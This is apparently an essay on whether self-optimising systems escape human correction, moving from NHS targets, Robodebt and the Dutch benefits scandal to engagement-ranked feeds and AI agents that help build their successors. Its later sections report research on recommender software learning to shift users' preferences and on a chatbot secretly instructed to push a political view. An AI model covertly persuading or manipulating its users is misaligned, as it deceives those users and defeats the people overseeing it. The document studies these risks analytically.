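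Some hospitals also kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed, and inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In the worst known case, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The eye clinic closely resembles the help desk used earlier to illustrate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because new and returning patients needed the same staff but only new patients counted towards the target.

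Nobody systematically audited the figures, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was real. Patient surveys offer a partial check. The share of emergency patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, but the official figure for the later year was much higher, at 96%. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. The surveys and the comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland support that view, though they do not show whether the gains outweighed the unmeasured harm.

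The health service, including its staff, was a self-optimising system. Its managers kept changing how they worked to raise a proxy. It also had feedback, because honest managers could see rivals gaining from manipulation and learn to copy them. Bevan and Hood describe another feedback loop in the Soviet economy, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A sensible factory director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, to avoid a much harder target the next year.

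Cheating was hard to correct partly because supervisors wanted good figures too. Soviet officials who were responsible for the same targets as the factories sometimes encouraged the cheating they should have caught. Bevan and Hood suspect that British ministers had a similar reason not to look closely. They recommend independent audits of the data, some uncertainty about what inspectors will check and when, and more visits in person, since staff often tell inspectors things that do not appear in the statistics.

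### How Robodebt invented income

In Australia, people's benefit payments depend on their earnings each fortnight, which they report to the benefits agency. The tax office has a figure for their annual earnings. From 2015 the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to compare the two figures and recover overpayments.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The system divided the yearly income figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the agency asked them to explain the difference. It demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

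Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. They claim benefits only while out of work and truthfully report no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Claiming benefits? | No | Yes |
| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | None, as there is no claim | A$1,000 |

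Averaging makes it wrongly appear that this person failed to declare A$13,000 of income. If each extra dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rule), the person would appear to owe A$6,500 but would owe nothing. The calculation would be correct for someone who earned exactly A$1,000 every fortnight, so the errors fell on people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, the commission's expert adviser, explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

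People contesting a debt might need evidence of their earnings from years before, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. If they could not produce it, the agency could deduct the debt from later benefits, or take it from their tax refunds or bank accounts.

The Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

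### Why Robodebt lasted more than four years

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. But the proposal that reached the Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

Public criticism was widespread by the end of 2016, and in January 2017 the government paused the scheme to make changes. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, concluded that April that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues while the proposal was being written. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who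 was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. But each ruling cancelled one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. The department did not appeal against rulings by tribunal member Terry Carney and others in 2017, but it rejected their reasoning and carried on averaging. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal would have made the cases, and any findings about the scheme, public.

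Budgets and careers help explain why. In a preface quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Royal Commission into Robodebt expressed surprise at "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go" to please ministers who wanted savings. The anti-corruption inquiry found that one senior official had unreasonably pressured staff to deliver the scheme quickly and within its early cost estimates. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some public servants who raised concerns felt silenced and left.

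Robodebt cost more than it saved. According to the news agency AAP, the Royal Commission found that it had delivered A$406 million of a planned A$4.7 billion in savings and had cost A$971 million. The forecast was still useful from the start, because a government can include expected savings in its budget before recovering any money.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, more than four years after the scheme began and nearly three after the pause. It later cancelled the debts and refunded the money. A class action brought A$112 million in compensation in 2021. After the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class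 action settlement* says that some individually assessed payments will not begin until mid-2028.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, used software to score applications for their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with high scores. The software learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that the authority also treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

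Learning of this kind can reinforce a bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each have mistakes on 10% of their forms. If officials check 500 families in the first group and 100 in the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. Software that counts only the mistakes found will rate the first group as five times riskier, so officials will check it even more. Dividing the mistakes by the number of checks avoids this error. The example shows how such a loop could arise, but not that it drove the Dutch scandal.

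The most severe harm came from how officials treated families after selecting them. From 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs, according to NL Times (2020). It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and reclaimed money they had already received. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid their own share by €200 could face a demand for the full €10,000. Parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what they had done wrong. Some lost their homes or marriages, and the authorities took some children into care.

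The number of families the authority harmed is uncertain. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that the authority had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and a common later estimate is 26,000. The government compensated 44,000 people. However, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this. If the sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims, which is close to the estimate of 26,000.

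The alleged overpayments also came from a poor proxy, the parents' own word. The government compensated parents who said it had stopped their benefits without sending a warning letter. Officials warned that the authority's records showed letters to many of them, but senior officials and politicians reportedly blocked the use of those records because they feared being accused of treating parents harshly again. Political pressure had shifted in the parents' favour, but the people in charge were still ignoring warnings from their own staff.

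The scandal became public in 2018, about six years after the harsh treatment began. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported that a parliamentary inquiry that year found ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had contributed to it. The whole government resigned the month after the inquiry's findings. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), set out to explain how the scandal happened. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) described a shift in officials' thinking from helping people to preventing fraud. Budget cuts and the move to digital services also left people with less help filling in their forms.

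### Resistance to correction without learning

| Condition | English health targets | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Yes: waiting and response times | Yes, for the department: savings | Yes: mistakes on forms stood in for fraud |
| Adjustment | Yes, by managers and staff | No: the averaging rule never learned | Partly: the risk software learned, but the repayment rules did not |
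| Feedback | Yes: managers learned from one another's results | No: the debts did not change the rule | Possible but not established |
| Divergence | Partly: many waits fell, but unmeasured care sometimes suffered | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to correction | Partly: supervisors had reasons not to look | Yes, for over four years | Yes, for about six years |
| Self-improvement | No | No | No |

Robodebt is the continuity argument's strongest evidence so far on resistance to correction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will usually have time to notice a problem and fix it. In Australia, people noticed the problem before the scheme began, and tribunals, journalists and claimants identified it again while it was running. The scheme continued even though Australia had independent courts, a free press and regular elections. Its eventual repeal came too late for the people who had died.

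Robodebt cannot show that self-optimisation makes a system dangerous or hard to stop. Its program followed a fixed rule, as the fund's selling program did in the Flash Crash, and it would have done the same damage if clerks had done the division by hand. A sceptic can reasonably say that the remedy is better government, and that a ban on learning software would not have prevented Robodebt. The scheme also fell well short of domination, because it affected only one part of life and people ended it.

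Supporters of the continuity argument can answer that people whose budgets and careers depended on a learning system would protect it just as well. This seems likely to me, and such a system might be harder to correct. Because Robodebt used one rule, a single legal opinion undermined every debt that depended on averaging alone. If software changes its rule every month, a court may rule against a version that is no longer in use. The Dutch case shows how much harder it is to correct mistakes when there is no single rule to strike down. When the ministry was asked how many parents it had wrongly compensated, it said it could not tell without reassessing every file.

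### Governments and newer AI

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia tell people when it automates decisions about them, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also called for a public body to audit such systems and for important tribunal rulings to be published. According to the anti-corruption inquiry, by February 2026 the government had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These two changes would address two of the main ways officials kept Robodebt going, whatever software a future scheme used.

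In May 2020 South Africa introduced a temporary grant for people in distress and used software to identify who was eligible. A think tank and a campaign group challenged the automated system, and the High Court found it unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the case was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). South African claimants can challenge the whole system in court, which Australian claimants could not do at the tribunal, but the process is slow.

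In the most recent example, from November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristics, such as race or disability. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave no figures and replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

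The two statements are compatible, because reviewing whether a claim is accurate is not a fraud investigation. But a promise that staff will decide offers only modest protection. Dutch officials also examined the applications that their software selected, and the harm followed from what they did next. The British department is under pressure to save money too, and has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. None of this shows that the model is unfair, and the model is a much more limited use of AI than replacing officials, which remains a future risk.

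The department could test the model by having staff review a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects, without telling them which are which. If the selected claims contained no more errors than the random ones, the model would be putting claimants through needless reviews. The random sample would also show whether the model was singling out particular groups whose claims were as accurate as anyone else's.

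## Recommender systems that learn from their users

A recommender system produces a separate ranking for each user and revises it as the user reacts, whereas Robodebt applied one fixed rule to everyone. This makes it much closer than Robodebt was to the self-optimising systems that people fear.

### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens a social media app, software collects posts the person might see and predicts how the person will react to each one. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In its general form, such software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

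score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take the first kind of action on this post, and w₁ is the value the company places on that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The app records what the user does next, and the company retrains its prediction model on those records.

People choose the weights, and a small change can reorder the feed. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 8% and 4%. If a like is worth 1 and a reply 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.48. If a reply is worth only 2, the photo scores 0.22 and the angry post 0.16.

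Retraining on clicks can transform a feed even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose two kinds of post each fill half of a feed, and the user clicks on 10% of the first kind and 12% of the second. After each round, the software multiplies each kind's share by its click rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. The ratio of the second kind to the first grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds it is about 6.2 to 1, so the second kind fills 86% of the feed.

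| Round | Second kind's share of the feed | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 71% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 86% | 11.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 11.9% |

The company gains little from this, since clicks rise by less than a tenth, but the user's feed looks completely different. Anyone who saw only the tenth round might think the user had little interest in the first kind of post.

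### Amplification, changed tastes and learned influence

Critics of social media often treat three different claims as one. The first is *amplification*, meaning that the recommender system shows people more of some content than they would otherwise see. The second is *induced preference shift*, meaning that the system changes what people want or believe. The third, and most alarming, is that the system learns to change people because changing them raises its score.

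The example above involves only amplification. Researchers can test whether a real system amplifies something by comparing its feed with a simpler one. To test whether it changes people, they have to follow users over time and compare them with similar users who had a different feed. Neither comparison can show that the software learned to change people in order to raise its score, because that depends on how the company trained it, which outsiders rarely know.

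The distinction matters to the wider dispute because a system that has learned to change people to raise its score is treating them as something else to optimise, much as the paperclip maximiser treats the world. A system that only amplifies what people already click on is still responding to them, however badly.

### Whether software would learn to change its users

Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day and clicks on 12% of quizzes but only 10% of celebrity gossip. After ten days of nothing but gossip, the user is hooked and clicks on 20% of it. Software that maximises today's clicks will always show quizzes, and will collect 360 clicks in a 30-day month. Software that maximises the month's clicks would do better to change the user by showing only gossip, which would bring 100 clicks in the first ten days and 400 in the next twenty.

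*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines three terms for this problem. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the learning method would lead the software to that behaviour given enough training, and *pursued* if the software actually behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to hook the user is always present, but it stays hidden when the software learns only from today's clicks. An engineer could reveal it by changing how the software learns, without changing how the score is calculated.

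To show how this could happen, Krueger and colleagues built simple tests. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The researchers set the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did.

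They then added an outer layer of learning called population-based training, which runs many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from having cooperated in the previous round, so they scored well and were copied. Cooperation here represents any investment in changing future conditions, which the designers had tried to rule out. Q-learning, the method used in the pricing experiments, also learned to cooperate in three of five runs without any outer layer.

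Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, users became more interested in whatever topic the software put at the top, and used the service less if the top story did not interest them. With population-based training, the software's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. This extra drift appeared only once the software was predicting more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training reduced the drift. If the pattern holds more widely, a weak system could pass a safety check that a stronger version would fail.

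The proposed remedy was to rotate the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. The paper acknowledges that the experiments are limited because the researchers built the drift in users' interests into the simulation. They showed that a change in training can make software exploit such drift, but not that any real feed has done so.

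*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposed that companies check for the problem before release. A company would first use past data to model how people's preferences respond to what they see. It could then predict how a new recommender would shift those preferences, compare the predicted shifts with ones it considers safe, and penalise the recommender during training for departing too far from them. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty kept preference shifts much closer to the safe ones. No one can observe real users' preferences directly, so the method has to infer them from behaviour, using an assumed model of how people choose. Someone also has to decide which shifts are safe.

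Some researchers have since looked for a better proxy. Milli and colleagues describe 2024 work by Agarwal and others on a recommender that learns from when users return to a platform. Deciding to return may reflect a more considered judgement than a click. This approach might filter out posts that people click on and immediately regret, but the user who got hooked on gossip would also come back.

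Companies already run something like Krueger's outer layer by hand. Platforms test different ranking algorithms on different groups of users to see which keep people coming back. If an algorithm that shifted people's tastes did better in these tests, the company might adopt it without anyone planning or even noticing the shift. This seems more likely in practice than software working out a long-term plan, but it remains a conjecture.

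### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The evidence for amplification is much stronger. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey platform. A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

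This design is better than counting which posts get the most attention. Angry posts might be popular because people choose to follow angry accounts, rather than because of the ranking. Comparing the ranked posts with the newest posts from the same accounts largely rules out the choice of accounts as the explanation.

The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

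| What participants rated | Effect of Twitter's ranking, compared with newest posts first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | up 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | up 0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | up 0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | up 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | down 0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, all posts | up 0.06 |
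| Reader's wish to see such posts, political posts | down 0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. So for political posts, the score was rising while users got less of what they said they wanted. This divergence was limited, because people slightly preferred the ranked posts overall.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what each user said they wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make them more comfortable without making them fairer to their opponents. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to rank, and Twitter had already selected half of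 those for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also looked at each feed at only one moment, which may have made the effects look too small. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so over the years the ranking also shapes the newest-first feed that served as the comparison. Writers who learn that angry posts do well may write more of them, which would affect both feeds.

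### Whether feeds change political opinions

It is harder to show that a feed changes people. Perhaps the best-known attempt took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes over up to three months.

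Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 people use a video site built to resemble YouTube, and gave some of them politically slanted recommendations. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they reported little change in people's views on policy, though the exposure was brief.

Also in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. For some users, it moved up posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and for others it moved them down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents. But the researchers chose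 the order, so the experiment does not show what effect X's own ranking has.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the real ranking in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They asked nearly 5,000 active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each of them to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. The experiment measured the effect of switching the ranking on among 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off among 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed.

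| Outcome (percentage points) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6, not significant |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans care about most | +4.7 | +0.9, not significant |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0, not significant |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8, not significant |
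| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2, not significant |

Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. Switching it off for a second group did not move opinions back. That group was three times as large as the first, so the study would probably have detected a reversal of similar size.

The difference may come from whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 22%) and fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). Its posts had attracted nearly five times as many likes on average. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned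 the ranking off would still be following the accounts they had found through it.

If this explanation is correct, the Facebook and Instagram result is less reassuring than it first appeared. Nearly everyone in that experiment had probably used a ranked feed for years, so it tested whether removing the ranking reversed its effects. Finding little change does not show that the ranking never had any. Gauthier and colleagues point out that quitting a platform altogether, which also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, has sometimes had political effects. For example, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

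The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Even on X, switching the ranking on had no effect on which party people supported or how strongly they preferred it to the other party. The Facebook and Instagram study had looked closely at polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift within weeks while political identities take much longer. A study that measures only party loyalty could therefore miss a change in opinions about current issues.

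The X result may not apply to all users. The people who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it over the default ranked feed, so they may respond differently from others. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but could not rule out differences in personality. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

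The study also does not show that the shift to the right was a by-product of pursuing engagement. The shift happened after Elon Musk bought the platform, and Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend partly on the owner's preferences. Musk cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. The same figures could come from an owner deliberately tilting the feed or from a ranking drifting by itself, but only drift would support the continuity argument.

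All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they cannot measure how a ranking changes what politicians, journalists and activists post. If ranking has most of its effect by changing what people write, these experiments will miss that part, because the treatment and control groups both read posts written for the same ranking.

### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

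Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes its own messages, and these can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts had chosen the issue, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but their prediction concerned getting people to act against their own interests, and donating to a children's charity hardly counts as doing so.

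In these conversations the AI was openly trying to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to promote a political view. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

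For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

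The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income partly because it relates to everyday conversations about work and money, and they expected nearly everyone to hear about it. After five weeks only a third of the group had. The researchers added an economics story to the news digest and some suggested topics to the home page of every group's app, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned.

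The shortage of opportunities explains only part of the difference. Among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments typically took up 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have worn off. It looked larger among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, though this comparison was not randomised.

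A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would be more likely to be caught. Even with these restrained instructions, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues also used a model that predicts which replies users will prefer, and it scored the covert replies well above openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training a chatbot to please users would therefore steer it away from obvious political argument.

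Feeds do not face the same restraint. About half the posts in both kinds of feed on X were political, so the ranking could promote political posts without users first raising the subject. Switching the ranking on also made people use X more, even as it changed their opinions. A company that wants attention therefore has a commercial reason to keep such a feed, but it would lose customers if its chatbot lectured them about politics.

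The experiment is a limited guide to what AI could do. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model specifically to persuade. The assistant also did not learn from its successes and failures, so it was not a self-optimising system and could not discover, over millions of conversations, which passing remarks worked best. On the other hand, the researchers had picked an issue on which most people's opinions are not firm, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect covert persuasion to be even less effective on more divisive issues.

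### Social media as a test of safe adoption

Measured against the six conditions, ranked feeds come closer than any of the earlier cases to the system that people fear.

| Condition | Met by ranked feeds? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Yes | Predicted clicks, replies and viewing time stand in for what users value |
| Adjustment | Yes | Companies retrain the predictions on users' behaviour |
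| Feedback | Yes | On X, the ranking changed whom people followed, and so what they saw later |
| Divergence | Partly | Twitter users liked the ranked political posts less, but the ranked feed as a whole slightly more |
| Resistance to correction | Partly | Users could switch the ranking off, but their opinions did not move back |
| Self-improvement | No | Engineers design and choose the rankings, and software took over some of that selection only in Krueger's simulation |

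These systems still fall well short of dominating society. The measured effects on opinion are modest and come from a single platform, and people can close the app. About a quarter of the X users in the 2023 study had already chosen the chronological feed.

But the sceptics' main assumption, that people can correct a harmful system in time, looks weaker for recommender systems than for the Flash Crash. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces arguably failed here and that regulators were slow. They describe a race in which TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations.

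Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that harm from social media is very hard to trace to its cause. When a self-driving car hits someone, there is a time, a place and usually a manufacturer to blame, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Ranking algorithms are only one of many possible causes of a country becoming angrier. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

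The feed experiments show how difficult the tracing is. To detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, Gauthier and colleagues had to recruit thousands of people and pay them for seven weeks, and X could have changed its algorithm at any point without telling the researchers. They published their results in *Nature* in February 2026, about two and a half years after the experiment, so they were describing a ranking from 2023. A regulator that waited for evidence of this quality would always be responding to an earlier version of the system.

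Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that some future uses of AI will be like transport and others like social media, and that governments should therefore start collecting evidence early in each new field. This advice is sensible, but in giving it they concede something to the continuity argument. Their confidence in human control depends on people noticing harm while it is still small, and they give little reason to expect that for uses of AI that resemble social media. A quarter of American adults now say social media is their main source of news, so the slow spread that is supposed to allow time for correction did not allow enough in this case.

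Chatbots may be easier to check than feeds. Every user sees a different feed, and researchers have had to ask volunteers to install software that records it. Covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its answers, so an outside auditor could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind. The audits would reveal a new slant in the answers, but not whether a person ordered it or the model picked it up in training.

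## AI systems that help to build their successors

None of the systems examined so far improved itself without people doing the work. This is most likely to change inside the companies that build AI, where AI systems now write much of the code, run experiments and occasionally supply ideas for the models that will replace them.

Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published by Fortune, reports that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, and others only for AI that does so autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. The sixth condition matches the stricter definition, and this autonomous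 form is the one that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, fears. AI works much faster than people, so research would speed up as AI took over more of it.

### The research loop, stage by stage

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training text included more worked solutions. Someone then has to write code that assembles the new text and trains a small model on it, run the experiment, and compare the result with a similar model trained on the old text. The researcher then has to judge whether the difference is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and whether it deserves computing power that other ideas also need. If so, the company includes the change in a full training run. The process becomes a loop when the new model helps with the next idea.

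OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's staff divided research work with AI agents. In January the agents mostly wrote research code. By August they also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

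AI agents may also be taking on more of the work of generating ideas. OpenAI staff interviewed for a follow-up report in November said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

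The stages that still need people limit how much speeding up the others can shorten a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code, 30 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI makes the same point about its own work, and adds that computing power may become a more important limit as others ease. Lines of code and hours of agent activity are therefore poor measures of how fast AI is improving.

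### How often agents finish the work

The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has more useful figures. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them with nobody stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at about 75% of jobs that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

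Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed. If, for example, half of all tasks were monitoring and half were the harder kind of coding, those two success rates would average 52%. If researchers moved to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved.

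Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request while people supervise. The estimate weights each task by the human working time it represents and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which makes it weaker evidence than a count of finished tasks. Narayanan observed that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart remained at 0%, and only that level would clearly satisfy the sixth condition.

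OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents are valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep access to the best agents, though the trade was hypothetical.

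### A test of open-ended research

Company figures cover tasks that a researcher has already chosen and assigned to AI. Some developers have tested AI on whole research projects by submitting AI-written papers to academic conferences. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why acceptance is a poor guide to quality. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

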